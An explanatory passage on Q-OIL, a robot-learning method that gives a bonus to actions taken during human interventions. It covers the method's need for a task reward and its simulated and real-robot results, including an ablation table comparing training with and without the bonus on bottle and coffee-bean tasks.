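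They argue that the bonus causes no lasting bias, because it makes up a smaller share of the data as takeovers become rare. Whether the bias fades for a particular action depends on whether the robot tries that action itself. If only the human has taken an action in some state, that action keeps its full bonus. When the robot is 50 steps from success, a bonus of 0.025 offsets about four extra steps, so the robot may prefer a correction that takes slightly longer. Once the robot starts to take that action without help, the new examples have no bonus, and the action's average bonus falls.

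Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL needs a task reward. Without one, the task critic would have a value of 0 everywhere, and the optimistic critic would only identify actions a human had once taken. The robot could copy corrections, but it couldn't learn which of them helped. Someone therefore has to define success or train software to detect it. In one real task, placing a pen in a bowl, a trained classifier gave a reward when it detected the pen inside. Mistakes in such a detector affect what the robot learns, however good the supervisor is.

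### How well the bonus works

Q-OIL succeeded more often than the earlier methods and needed fewer interventions when four people supervised two simulated tasks. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher and almost 30% less human effort on three tasks with a real robot arm, but one person supervised all the training.

The simulations also varied the quality of the corrections. When the supervisor's policy always succeeded, most methods learned quickly, and copying corrections worked about as well as anything else. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest supervisors. These supervisors followed the progress rule, which comes from the same pilot study that inspired Q-OIL, so they don't provide independent evidence about other kinds of human behaviour.

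The clearest test of the bonus compares Q-OIL with the same method when *b* is 0. Both versions started from a large pretrained model and learned to correct its movements on a two-armed robot. The two tasks were putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket and pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker.

| | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle in pocket, 30 attempts | 50% | 0% |
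| Beans in beaker, 10 attempts | 70% | 30% |
| Human control during training, bottle task | 18% | 25% |
| Human control during training, beans task | 11% | 24% |

The difference on the bottle task is too large to be luck in the test attempts. On the beans task, two equally good policies would differ by at least as much as these did about 18% of the time. Each method also appears to have had only one training run per task, so part of the difference on either task could come from variation between training runs. Both versions learned the easier first part of each task, picking up the bottle or passing the test tube from one hand to the other. The bonus seems to have helped most with the difficult final part, where corrections may be most useful for guiding exploration.
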